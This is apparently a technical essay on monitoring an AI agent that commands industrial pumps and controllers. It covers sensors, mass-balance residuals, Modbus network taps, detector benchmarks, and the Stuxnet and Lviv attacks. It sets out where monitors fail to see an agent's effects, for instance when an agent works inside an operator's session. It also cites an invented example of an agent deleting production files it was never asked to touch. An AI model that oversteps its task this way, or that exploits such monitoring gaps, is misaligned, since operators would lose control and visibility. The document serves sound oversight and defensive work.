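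At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. Three alarms at different levels should have warned the supervisors, but all three depended on the stuck gauge, so none sounded. The petrol then reached the high-level switch, which failed to operate. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. CCTV recorded the vapour, but staff learned of it from tanker drivers and members of the public. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, and the vapour exploded almost immediately. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one.

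The switch was independent of the gauge in every obvious way. It had its own mechanism, lifted by the tank's floating lid, and its own alarm circuit. It failed because of the way people tested it. A technician could raise a lever on the switch to simulate a full tank and set off the alarm. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal but was disabled when the lever was lowered, a position useful only for detecting low levels in other tanks. The design relied on a padlock to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not made this clear. The maintenance contractor's staff left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. A technician could therefore show that the alarm circuit worked and still leave the switch unable to trigger it. After the explosion, *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from the UK safety regulator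 HSE, told other operators to check the same manufacturer's switches. HSE extended the warning to some further models in June 2010.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, and nobody established the cause. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, which was itself often disabled, and that this in turn made the depot depend more on the gauge. Management did not examine the two together.

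A flow reading would have helped the supervisors, who could not see whether the pipeline was running or how fast, because another site controlled it. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Even at the lower rate, about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered the tank between 3:05 and 5:37, nearly a quarter of its capacity, while the displayed level did not move. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data. The red "stop" button on the supervisors' screen had never been connected, so to act on such an alarm they would have had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site.

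A utility that adds a current sensor should test it by running the pump itself, then repeat the test after the technician closes the cabinet, because testing may have disturbed the sensor.

The utility must also withhold the start command from the agent while the sensor is out of service, however long the repair takes. At Buncefield, it was known by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet the depot kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until 1 July. The NRC (1981) rules for the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey were stricter. They required an acoustic monitor for each relief and safety valve, with a temperature sensor as a backup. If both failed on one valve while the acoustic monitor on the next valve still worked, the plant had seven days to repair one of them or it had to put the reactor into cold shutdown within 24 hours. Under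 later NRC rules, if a safety valve's acoustic monitor failed, staff had to lower the alarm threshold on a neighbouring valve's monitor, presumably so that it would pick up noise from both valves. They could raise the threshold again if background noise set off the alarm.

### Sending the readings out

Sending readings from new sensors through the old control system would add to its traffic and make the sensors depend on the equipment they are supposed to check. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants, has published a design called the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), which sends monitoring data over a second communication channel and leaves the control system as it is. Existing HART instruments and added sensors feed this channel, and a server collects their data in a standard format for monitoring programs, including AI.

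Bayer is the best-documented user of NOA. Its process analysers, including complex instruments such as spectrometers, had often reported a problem only as "measuring device defective", and a technician then had to work out what was wrong. After tests, Bayer began using NOA to collect condition data from more than 4,000 measuring points. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, which promote the design, estimate the potential savings at six figures in euros. That is roughly 25 to 250 euros a point, which is encouraging only if each connection is cheap. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, reports that a Bayer engineer also worked with Beckhoff on a compact device that reads HART signals into the side channel.

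According to the status report, NOA's monitoring functions have to meet lower requirements than core automation does, for example on availability. A late vibration reading does little harm to a maintenance plan. But if an agent controls a pump and the same channel carries the only evidence that the pump has failed to stop, the operator has to hold that channel to a higher standard than its designers did.

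The status report calls the exits from the control system into the side channel "NOA diodes". SA Instrumentation & Control, a trade magazine, says the word "diode" is meant to convey that information can come out without anyone getting in. But NOA also allows a path back into the plant, where incoming requests are checked, so an operator who wants one-way traffic has to leave that path out.

A true data diode uses hardware to keep data flowing one way. Typically, a light source on the plant side sends data through an optical fibre to a detector on the office side, which has no light source to send anything back. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, says that a diode prevents a wrong setting from restoring two-way traffic. Because the receiver can't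 request lost messages, the plant has to number its messages or repeat them. A diode also doesn't check the data, so false readings pass through too. For lower risks, NCSC accepts one-way protocols backed by network rules.

NCSC also wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that the plant accepts no connections from outside. This protects less than a diode, because a connection opened from inside can still carry replies back in. For sharing past readings, NCSC recommends copying the historian one way to a buffer network between the plant and the offices, where other systems can query the copy. That would suit an agent studying last month's pumping, but it may be too slow for the current sensor, depending on how often the historian collects and copies readings.

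CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer that plants send the required data out rather than give an AI system standing access, which would make the system a permanent path for attacks. CISA says traffic in well-separated industrial networks usually flows outward anyway.

An agent that only advises can work entirely from data pushed to it, but one that sends commands also needs an inbound connection. That connection can be narrow and separate from the one that carries the readings. Then neither the agent nor an intruder who takes it over can use the monitoring channel to reach a controller or alter the sensors, so people can judge the agent by readings it can't change at the source.

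The NCSC warns that wireless signals carry beyond the site fence and that attackers can easily intercept them, and potentially inject false ones, if nobody has secured the network. A wireless sensor added to a pump is part of the edge of the plant's network, even if no network diagram shows it.

### Retrofit, replace, or keep the agent off

Replacing the controller and adding sensors solve different problems. According to CISA, newer components can support security logging, secure protocols and identity checks. These would help establish who sent a command. But a new PLC with the old wiring still cannot detect whether pump 2 is turning. A current clamp shows that the motor is running, but not who started it.

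Few operators publish what either option cost them. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI call migration to a new control system that supports their modular standard "extremely expensive", so owners want to upgrade the systems they have. A plant can sometimes modernise one unit at a time. The chemical company Evonik added a cooling unit with a standard interface to an existing plant in Singapore, and the integration took a few days. About 80% of the work was importing the unit's operator screens directly, and the rest was manual adjustment.

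For a retrofit, the review that CISA recommends for changes often includes a request for an outage, and it covers whether an old cabinet has the space and power for new equipment. Every added sensor needs testing and maintenance for as long as the agent depends on it. If a controller still switches its pump reliably, retrofitting will usually be less trouble than replacing the controller. It makes sense to fit limit switches and signal isolators during an outage that the plant has already planned.

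Retrofitting is a weaker choice when the main concern is an impostor sending commands. NCSC says owners should treat obsolete products as untrusted and not use them to enforce security. It accepts separating them from the rest of the network, or putting a protocol gateway in front of them, as temporary measures while the owner sets a timetable for replacement. Connecting an agent to such a controller adds another sender to a device that can't distinguish between senders, which is a reason to replace the controller sooner.

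If no affordable sensor can reveal a failed command in time, the agent is not allowed to issue that command. An agent may also add little. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established technology already meets the need before using AI. A fixed program that starts pump 2 when the tank falls below two metres does most of what the utility wants. The agent might save money by pumping when electricity is cheap, but across several hundred stations those savings would have to cover the cost of the sensors, the links and the technicians who test them.

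## Working out whether a command took effect

A utility that can't pay for a current sensor at every pumping station still has its tank levels. If it knows roughly how much water customers are drawing, it can predict the next level on the assumption that the pump obeyed its last order, then compare the prediction with the reading that arrives. The prediction comes from a mass balance, which for a tank with vertical sides is:

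change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

The residual is the actual reading minus the predicted one. A large residual means the pump, the sensor or the demand estimate is at fault.

### A stuck pump shows in one reading

The tank in the earlier example has a floor area of 100 square metres, a pump that delivers 200 cubic metres an hour and a level reading every 15 minutes. Customers are drawing 100 cubic metres an hour, and the agent orders the pump off just after a reading of 3.0 metres. If the pump stops, the tank loses 25 cubic metres before the next reading and the level falls by 0.25 metres, to 2.75. If the pump keeps running, the tank gains 25 cubic metres and the level rises to 3.25, which gives a residual of 0.5 metres.

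Suppose the demand estimate is typically wrong by 30 cubic metres an hour. Over 15 minutes, that is an error of 7.5 cubic metres, or 0.075 metres of level. The residual is more than six times as large, so one reading is enough to tell whether the command took effect. The utility hardly needs the estimate here, because customers only draw water out. The level can't rise with the pump off, and with the pump running it rises by at least 0.25 metres even at full demand.

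The timing of the order matters more. If the agent sends it one minute before a reading, a stuck pump will have added only 0.033 metres by then, which is within the uncertainty. The pump takes four and a half minutes to produce a residual of 0.15 metres, twice the uncertainty. If the agent sends the order slightly less than four and a half minutes before a reading, that evidence won't appear until the next reading. It can therefore take 19 and a half minutes to arrive, nearly all of the 20 minutes the utility has to notice a failed stop.

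An energy balance provides the same check for heat. A 10-kilowatt heater warms a tonne of water by about 2°C in 15 minutes, so if the agent has ordered the heater on and the temperature hasn't risen by then, the heater probably isn't working.

### A worn pump takes much longer

Now suppose the pump runs when ordered but has lost 10% of its output. The missing 20 cubic metres an hour lower each reading by 0.05 metres, which is less than the ordinary error in the demand estimate. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that in one reading would give constant false alarms.

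Adding up the residuals helps because the missing water always pushes the sum the same way, while errors in the demand estimate partly cancel. After n readings the shortfall is 0.05 × n metres, but if the demand errors are independent, the uncertainty is only 0.075 × √n metres. At nine readings the shortfall is 0.45 metres, twice the uncertainty of 0.225 metres. Even at that threshold, the alarm has only about an even chance of sounding, because the demand errors push the sum below the threshold as often as above it.

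A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The table assumes 300 such stations, each tested once a day, with independent errors that follow a bell curve.

| Alarm threshold | Readings needed | Pumping time | False alarms, all stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the uncertainty | 9 | 2 h 15 min | About 7 a day |
| Three times the uncertainty | 21 | 5 h 15 min | About 2 every 5 days |

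At full demand, pumping for nine readings would raise the tank level from 3.0 metres to 4.8, so in practice the sum has to carry over from one pumping session to the next.

The weak assumption is that errors in the demand estimate are independent from one reading to the next. On a hot Sunday, customers may draw more than expected all day. If demand runs 30 cubic metres an hour above the estimate for nine readings in a row, the level ends up 0.675 metres too low even with a healthy pump, a larger shortfall than the worn pump causes.

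The usual running sum is a little different from this one. Engineers call it CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives a common form:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + size of residual − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold, and the sum then restarts at zero. The allowance keeps ordinary errors from accumulating, but it can hide a small fault. With an allowance of 0.1 metres, a stuck pump adds 0.4 to the sum at the first reading. The worn pump's residuals average about 0.07, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold from the false-alarm rate an operator will accept, which seems better than setting the threshold first.

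### What the level can't separate

Part of a plant's state is observable if it can be worked out from the available readings, the known commands and a model of the process. The tank's level makes it possible to tell whether the pump has stopped but not, strictly, whether it has worn, because the level depends only on inflow minus outflow. A pump delivering 20 cubic metres an hour too little produces the same readings as customers drawing 20 too much, for as long as both last. The running sum therefore works only to the extent that the utility knows the demand from another source. A flow meter on either the inflow or the outflow pipe would distinguish a worn pump from higher demand.

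When both the model and the sensor are imperfect, engineers combine them:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

K, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves from the model's prediction towards the sensor reading. If the model predicts 2.75 metres, the sensor reads 2.85 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 2.78 metres. This is state estimation in its simplest form. A Kalman filter, the best-known version, calculates K from the expected errors of the model and the sensor. It can also estimate quantities that nobody measures, such as demand, provided they can be inferred from the available measurements. Choosing K involves a compromise, because a high K makes the estimate follow the sensor closely even when the sensor drifts.

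### Tests on water plants and a power grid

Most published tests of these methods come from security research, in which someone deliberately disrupted the process. The tests are still useful for overseeing an agent, because a pump that fails to respond to a command has the same effect on the tank whatever the cause.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared single-reading tests with running sums on SWaT, a room-sized water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. In one trial, an acid-dosing pump kept running after it was ordered to stop but reported that it had stopped, much like the welded relay in the tank example. The running sum detected this and the single-reading test did not, although both had thresholds set for the same 1% chance of a false alarm. For one of the plant's tanks, they used the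 water balance above, recalculated every second, and judged an average of 170 minutes between false alarms tolerable. That is more than eight false alarms a day, and the average is based on only about three alarms in an eight-hour run.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a large working water utility in the United States. Of the signals they extracted from its PLCs, 91.5% never changed and only 3.2% varied continuously. A balance needs continuously varying signals, so even a plant with thousands of registers may have few places to apply one.

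Writing the equations by hand is slow. Experts from Singapore's water agency spent months on a model of SWaT and failed to produce one. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, let software search for the equations instead. Their program, GeCo, tries to predict each signal from up to three others and keeps the equation that best fits a record of normal operation. For one SWaT tank it found:

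next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This is a water balance, which the program derived from the data. The two factors should be equal, and they differ by less than 3%. GeCo then keeps a running sum of residuals for every signal, with the allowance and threshold taken from normal operation.

Wolsing and colleagues tested it on four public sets of recordings, and Wagner, Bader and colleagues ran it on a simulated power grid in *Sherlock* (2025).

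| Recording | Process | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment, research plant | 31 of 36 | 4 |
| WADI | Water distribution, research plant | 11 of 14 | 0 |
| HAI | Power generation and water, partly simulated | 45 of 50 | 8 |
| BATADAL | Water network, simulated | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| Sherlock | Power grid, simulated | 15 of 18 | 94 |

On SWaT, four false alarms is about one a day. For comparison, 33 rules written by experts caught 19 of the 36 attacks with three false alarms. Wolsing and colleagues tuned two settings separately for each recording, so a utility with no recorded faults to tune against might do worse.

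The grid result is the most worrying. The 94 false alarms came in a 12-hour test that compressed a week of electricity demand. Ordinary switching and maintenance caused 30 of them, even though Wagner and colleagues had already removed the measurements that such events changed most. Nobody could do that on a working grid. A simpler detector caught 16 attacks and raised 33 false alarms, all from ordinary events. Two other detectors each raised a single alarm that lasted for most of the test.

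Software trained on past operation tends to treat an unfamiliar state as a fault, but some valid states never occur in the training record. An agent that tries new combinations of pumps would presumably set off more of these false alarms. A water balance based on the tank's dimensions and the pumps' rated flows holds for any combination, which is a good reason to write it by hand for something as simple as a tank.

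### From simulators to real plants

Fault detectors that do well on simulated plants often do much worse on real ones. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 methods on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant and on recordings from a real pilot distillation plant. They scored each method with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faults caught. The average score was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the real plant. They also cite work in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulation, which suggests that the simulated faults are too easy to detect.

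Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation, faults that grew gradually, and automatic control that hid them. For instance, if a program holds the tank at 3.0 metres, a worn pump runs longer and the level looks normal. The fault shows in the pump's running time, so a detector needs the commands as well as the readings. In distillation, faults took 10 to 60 minutes to develop, and operators had to wait for a reliable alarm.

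Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, first set each detector's false-alarm rate and then measured what it could catch. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. At the 0.1% rate, Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real test loop filled with liquid sodium. This table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each kind flagged.

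| Disturbance | Detector | Simulator | Real loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | Classical statistics | 100% | 6% |
| Oscillating flow | Neural network | 34% | 1% |
| Drifting sensor | Classical statistics | 100% | 100% |
| Drifting sensor | Neural network | 100% | 10% |

Hartung and colleagues found the opposite on their plant, where the best neural networks outperformed the simpler methods. The two studies used different faults and scores, and neither is much reason for a utility to choose a detector by its type. A utility would learn more by trying several on its own records.

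One of Blakely's detectors measured only how fast readings change, and it rated a stuck sensor as healthier than a working one because a working sensor always has some noise. A detector that compares levels easily detected the same stuck sensor. The first detector would have been no use on the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

Neither study provides much evidence about the minutes after a command. Hartung and colleagues removed startups and shutdowns from their data. In the sodium loop's record, 96.4% of the segments were steady operation and none was a startup or shutdown. The overseer most needs the check to work while an agent's command is moving the plant from one state to another.

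### Why a high benchmark score can mislead

SWaT, the most common benchmark in this field, has recordings of seven normal days and four days containing 36 attacks. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), attacks make up 12.1% of the test data. By contrast, a real pump might fail to stop once in several years.

*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.983 on SWaT, in a test where 45% of the sequences were attacks. The detector wrongly flagged 342 of 16,496 normal sequences, or 2.1%. At that rate, a tank with 96 readings a day would produce about two false alarms a day. If the pump stuck once a year, the operator would get more than 700 false alarms for each real one.

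The attacks also vary greatly in length. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that one lasted ten hours, which is about two thirds of all the attack time in the recording. When researchers score every moment separately, a detector that finds only this attack scores higher than one that finds every attack except this one.

Many papers use a more generous rule, which credits a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. *Position* (2024) shows that random guesses can score well under this rule, and says researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark. *PhaseNet++* (2026) doesn't use this rule and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal operation. This is a fairer approach, though about one in every hundred normal windows will trigger a false alarm.

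Testing on more plants would help, but *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and found that they used an average of 1.3 datasets each. Better data has begun to appear. *NoBOOM* (2025) collects recordings from real chemical processes, including one running at BASF.

A false alarm at a pumping station sends the technician on an 80-minute round trip, though someone in the control room can sometimes rule it out first. Wolsing and colleagues showed six engineers three real SWaT attacks and one false alarm, with the predicted and measured values side by side. The engineers made one mistake in 18 judgements of real attacks, and three of the six recognised the false alarm. Six people is a small sample, but an alarm that names the tank and shows its predicted and measured levels is easier to judge than a single score for the whole plant.

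Automatic responses to alarms need more care. Urbina and colleagues argue that the plant has to stay safe even when the alarm is false. If an alarm triggers a block on the agent's start command and nobody else starts the pump, the tank can run dry in three hours at full demand.

### Faults that a balance will miss

Some faults are too small to detect quickly from the available readings. A pipe leaking 5 cubic metres an hour lowers the tank by 0.0125 metres per reading. With the daytime uncertainty of 0.075 metres, the running sum would need 144 readings, or 36 hours, to reach twice the uncertainty. It is better to run the test when demand is low. At night, the demand estimate might be accurate to within 5 cubic metres an hour, and four readings would be enough.

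Models also go out of date as equipment wears. If the utility keeps the pump's original figure of 200 cubic metres an hour, false alarms become more common every year. Refitting the model to recent data stops the false alarms but also hides the pump's wear. Keeping the old figures alongside the new ones would at least show how far the pump has declined.

A balance does not detect a constant error in the level, because it uses only changes in level. At Taum Sauk, the displayed level stayed still for 12 minutes while both pumps were running, which would have produced a large residual in a balance. Once the sensors had stopped moving, the display would have risen at the right rate again, though several feet too low, and the residual would have returned to nearly zero. An alarm triggered by the residual should therefore stay on until someone has explained what caused it.

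Comparing sensors with each other doesn't reveal a fault they share, as the Taum Sauk sensors did when their pipes moved. A shared conversion error can be just as hard to see. In the earlier example, the PLC set to the wrong range overstates every level by a fifth, so it shows a 0.25-metre fall as 0.30 metres. The residual of 0.05 metres is well inside the uncertainty, but at a true level of 3.0 metres the display is 0.6 metres too high. If somebody has falsified the readings, a balance calculated from them may be worthless.

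Some differences in the equipment's state don't affect the readings. If the station has two identical pumps and pump 1 starts when the agent ordered pump 2, the tank fills at the same rate. No threshold or model can distinguish the two cases from those readings, so the utility needs a sensor on each pump.

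## Watching commands on the network, and what this misses

Protocol-level monitoring means reading the messages on an industrial network to see which commands and values pass. If an agent sends a command to one of two identical pumps, the tank's level can't show which one, but the register number in the command can. This monitoring suits old equipment because a separate computer reads a copy of the messages, so the controller needs no new features and communicates as before.

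### Copying and reading the traffic

CISA's zero trust guidance describes two common ways to copy the traffic. A tap is a small device, fitted partway along a network cable, that passes everything on and sends a duplicate to the monitoring computer. A SPAN port is a socket on a network switch configured to repeat the traffic from other sockets. Neither sends anything to the PLC, so neither can knock it offline as a scan might. Fitting a tap usually means briefly unplugging the cable. A SPAN port avoids that, but a busy switch may drop some of the copies, and the simplest switches don't have one.

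CISA advises operators to prioritize the places where the plant's network meets the office network. That suits an agent running on an office server, since every command it sends has to cross that boundary.

The copy is a stream of bytes, which a program called a parser splits into fields according to the protocol's rules. CISA maintains a free monitoring tool, Malcolm, with parsers for common industrial protocols. Most of the traffic is routine. A control server that polls forty stations every 20 seconds sends 172,800 requests a day, while the agent's commands might account for a few dozen messages. The parser can pick out those commands because reading a register and writing to one have different codes.

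A tap can't hold a message back. By the time an alert appears, the PLC has normally acted on the order.

### One order and its reply

Many old controllers use Modbus, a publicly documented protocol from 1979. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) describes what each message contains.

Suppose the agent issues a command to turn on pump 2, and the control server sends it over an ordinary computer network as a 12-byte message. The first seven bytes are the header described in Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006), and the last five are the command. The table shows the bytes in hexadecimal (base 16), where 2A is 42 and 0B is 11.

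| Field | Request | Meaning | Normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | 00 2A | Message number 42 | 00 2A |
| Protocol identifier | 00 00 | Modbus | 00 00 |
| Length | 00 06 | Six more bytes follow | 00 06 |
| Unit identifier | 07 | Station 7 | 07 |
| Function code | 06 | Write one register | 06 |
| Register address | 00 0B | Register 12 (messages count from zero) | 00 0B |
| Register value | 00 01 | On | 00 01 |

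The reply is the same 12 bytes, because the specification defines the normal reply as an echo of the request, which the PLC returns after writing to the register. The reply is therefore fairly good evidence that register 12 now holds a 1, but a station with a blown fuse would return the same bytes.

Modbus has a separate function for writing on/off outputs, which the specification calls coils. The PLC also replies to this function with an echo, which it sends after "the coil state has been written". This coil is a bit in the PLC's memory, so the PLC can send the echo even if the copper coil in the relay has burnt out.

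If the PLC rejects a command, it returns function code 86 instead of 06, followed by a number giving the reason: the PLC doesn't support the function, the register doesn't exist, the value is unacceptable, or the write failed. These are all faults in handling the message. The agent that wrote 45 to a speed register scaled in tenths of a hertz would probably get the normal echo, because the function accepts any value from 0 to 65,535 unless the manufacturer has set narrower limits.

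On a serial line or a simple radio link, the same order takes eight bytes: a station address, the five bytes of the order and a two-byte error check. The message has no transaction number, so a monitor has to match replies to requests by their sequence. If the control server sends an order twice and only one echo comes back, the monitor can't determine which request the echo belongs to.

### Learned behaviour and written rules

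Once a parser has extracted the orders, something has to pick out the ones that matter. CISA's guidance describes two main approaches.

Baseline-based detection flags traffic that departs from a statistical model of past traffic. CISA considers this highly effective in industrial networks, which change little, but the learning period has to cover every way the plant operates. At a pumping station where a standby pump runs only in the hottest weeks and technicians drain the tank each winter, that could take a full year.

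Specification-based detection compares each message with a written description of valid behaviour, which CISA likens to the design of a simple safety system. For the pumping station, the description might allow only the control server to write, limit register 12 to 0 or 1 and the speed register to between 300 and 500, and permit at most six starts an hour.

| Event | Learned baseline | Written rules |
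|---|---|---|
| An unknown computer writes to register 12 | Alert | Alert |
| The agent writes 45 to the speed register, intending 45 hertz | Alert if the model covers values | Alert |
| The agent tries a new but safe combination of pumps | Probably a false alert | No alert |
| The agent starts the pump with the tank at 4.9 metres | Probably no alert | Alert only if a rule uses the level |
| The relay welds shut and the pump runs on after a stop order | No alert | No alert |

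Commercial products mix learned and fixed rules. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024), in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, list several Modbus alerts from Dragos, the industrial security company they work for. One goes off the first time a write reaches a particular device. An agent that writes to several hundred stations would set it off once for each and never again. Two other alerts are fixed rules, which need no learning. One covers any write from outside the plant's network, and the other covers a command that puts a device into "listen only" mode, in which it stops responding.

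If the monitor's learning period ends before the agent starts work, the monitor will raise false alarms, as detectors trained on past readings do. If the learning period includes the agent's first few weeks, the baseline will include any mistakes the agent made during that time.

Written rules avoid this, but someone has to write them for each station from a register list that may be out of date. Numbering can also cause mistakes. Register 12 is sent over the network as address 11, so an engineer who enters 12 in a tool that expects addresses will monitor register 13 instead. The monitor will then miss any commands to register 12, and their absence from the log can look like good behaviour. Sending one harmless command and checking that the monitor reports it under the right name would catch this error.

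Written rules seem better for the agent's own commands, because an engineer can state the safe range of a speed register before the agent ever uses it. A baseline is more useful for noticing an unexpected sender. In either case, CISA wants operators involved to reduce false alarms.

### What a valid message leaves open

None of the 12 bytes identifies the sender, and senders can share or forge a network address. CISA suggests watching the timing of requests. If a control server polls each station every 20 seconds and requests start arriving from its address every 12 seconds, somebody else may be using the address. An agent doesn't send orders on a fixed schedule, so timing does little to distinguish genuine orders from forged ones.

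The numbers also have no engineering meaning on their own, because the specification lets each manufacturer decide how registers correspond to equipment. A register that contains FF F6 holds 65,526 if it stores only positive numbers and −10 if it allows negative ones. In a temperature register that counts in tenths of a degree, −10 would mean one degree below zero. The parser can't tell from the message which value is correct, so a monitor without the right register list may report that temperature as 6,552.6 degrees, or apply a limit to the wrong quantity.

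Even with a perfect list, a command that is harmless at one moment can do damage at another. Starting pump 2 is routine when the tank level is 2 metres but a mistake when it is 4.9 metres. Restarting a motor a dozen times in quick succession may overheat it, though a single restart does no harm. CISA notes that predicting a command's effect on the process requires a sophisticated understanding of the plant. At Taum Sauk, a network monitor would presumably have recorded ordinary pump commands and a plausible water level until the reservoir overflowed.

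A rule can take the level into account, but then it depends on the reading. In two well-known attacks the readings were false.

### What operators could see at Natanz and Lviv

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. While it was disrupting the machines, the operators' screens showed normal readings. In January 2010, about five months before security researchers found the software, international inspectors reportedly noticed that staff were removing an unusual number of centrifuges. A tap on the link between the controllers and the control room would probably have copied the same normal readings. To notice the damage sooner, the operators would have needed a measurement that did not pass through those controllers, such as vibration.

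The second attack, which used ordinary Modbus commands, cut off heating in Lviv, Ukraine. It began late in the evening of 22 January 2024 and targeted a district heating company that supplied more than 600 apartment buildings. Restoring the heating took almost two days, in sub-zero temperatures. Graham and colleagues, who got the details from Ukraine's security service, report that the attackers replaced the controllers' internal software with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on. This caused a loss of view, which means operators can no longer see the state of equipment that may still be running. The controllers also reported false measurements. According to SecurityWeek, they showed the water as hot when it was cold, so the system stopped heating it and pumped cold water to customers.

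In April 2024, Dragos found a program that it calls FrostyGoop and believes the attackers used in Lviv. FrostyGoop reads and writes registers with standard Modbus functions, including the one in the table above. Antivirus products did not flag it at the time. Investigators think the attackers may have entered the network in April 2023, nine months before anyone lost heating.

A tap could have helped in Lviv. The commands went straight to the controllers from the attackers' own computers, so a rule against writes from unknown addresses should have raised an alert. Dragos draws the same lesson and has a commercial interest in it because it sells such rules, but the lesson does seem to follow from the facts. The rule would have missed the same commands if they had come from the company's own control server. In that case, a monitor would have needed limits on the values, and someone would have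 had to know the actual water temperature.

### Orders that never pass the tap

A tap copies only what passes through the cable it is attached to. In the tank example, a tap in the control centre records the order sent to the radio, but not whether the station received it. The tap also misses anything done at the station itself, such as a technician plugging a laptop into the PLC, or someone turning a switch on the panel from "auto" to "hand" and running the pump directly.

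The modules of a larger PLC exchange data over a backplane, a circuit board inside the cabinet that joins them, so a network tap doesn't record that traffic. The PLC's own program can also start and stop the pump. If the agent changes the level at which the pump starts, the tap records one command, but the PLC may then start the pump hundreds of times without another message. Counting commands on the network would therefore understate the agent's effects.

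Old serial lines need their own kind of tap because equipment built for modern network cables can't read them. Some serial Modbus devices also keep a small event log. The specification describes a log of up to 64 bytes, each recording the status of one message the device sent or received, but not any value written. Once the log is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. If a request and its reply take one entry each, polling every 20 seconds fills the log in under 11 minutes.

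The monitor can't read some of the traffic that passes the tap. The proprietary protocols that hamper asset surveys are one cause, and encryption is another. Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describes a secure version of Modbus that encrypts each message as websites do and identifies both ends with digital certificates. This largely establishes who sent an order, but a tap between the two ends typically copies only encrypted bytes.

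CISA prefers signing messages, which shows who sent them and whether anyone has altered them but leaves them readable. It adds that, with signing, an expired certificate won't stop the plant. If a gateway encrypts traffic for an old PLC, the operator can put the tap between the gateway and the PLC, where the messages are still unencrypted.

### An agent in someone else's session

If an operator logs in to the SCADA system and lets an AI agent on the same computer click the buttons, the server sends the PLC the same 12 bytes as it would for the operator's own click and records the operator's name in its log. CISA notes that operators in some plants share accounts, so the name may not identify a person.

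The MBT Magazine opinion column *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* argues that this can happen at plants that have never approved an agent. AI tools can run on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's permissions and reach whatever the engineer has open. In one of the column's invented examples, an engineer asks an agent to make the laptop faster, and the agent deletes large, apparently unused files. Some of them are production records on a shared plant drive that the engineer had open through a remote session. The engineer had permission to delete them, so the deletion would not look unauthorised.

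The column gives no figures for how common this is, but it fits Krans and Idzikowski's report that plant staff are trying out AI tools on their own. Network monitoring is poorly suited to detecting this. CISA says monitors inside a network don't typically reveal misuse of remote access until harmful commands begin.

An approved agent is easier to monitor. If it has its own account and computer, a tap between that computer and the SCADA server can record each of its requests separately from other users' requests. Beyond the server, the requests are all mixed together.

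### Rebooting a plant on the basis of six packet counts

A monitor that can't read the messages can still count them. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a program to decide from such counts whether to reboot parts of a plant under attack. They tested it at KTH in Stockholm on a software replica of a plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks.

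Every 30 seconds the program received six packet counts: one for traffic between the sections of the network, one for traffic between each of the three supervisory computers and the offices, and one for traffic between each of the two PLCs and the supervisory computers. The program could then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset rebooted the equipment and changed its address and login details, which could briefly interrupt the process.

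Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of these periods, about 14 days of traffic, to learn how the counts varied. Relating the counts to the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million periods, so they related the counts only to what the attacker was doing at the time. They then trained the program in a simulation that gave it 10 penalty points for each period with a tank under the attacker's influence, 3 for resetting a tank's process and 2 for resetting a supervisory computer. The simulation also gave smaller penalties as the attacker got closer to the tanks.

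The best version kept 500 running guesses about how far the attacker had progressed. Le and Stadler ran it on the replica 20 times against each of three styles of attacker, for 50 minutes per run. Its penalties were lower than those of versions that worked directly from recent counts. They were also close to those of a program that could see the true state of everything, even though the best version had only six numbers to work from.

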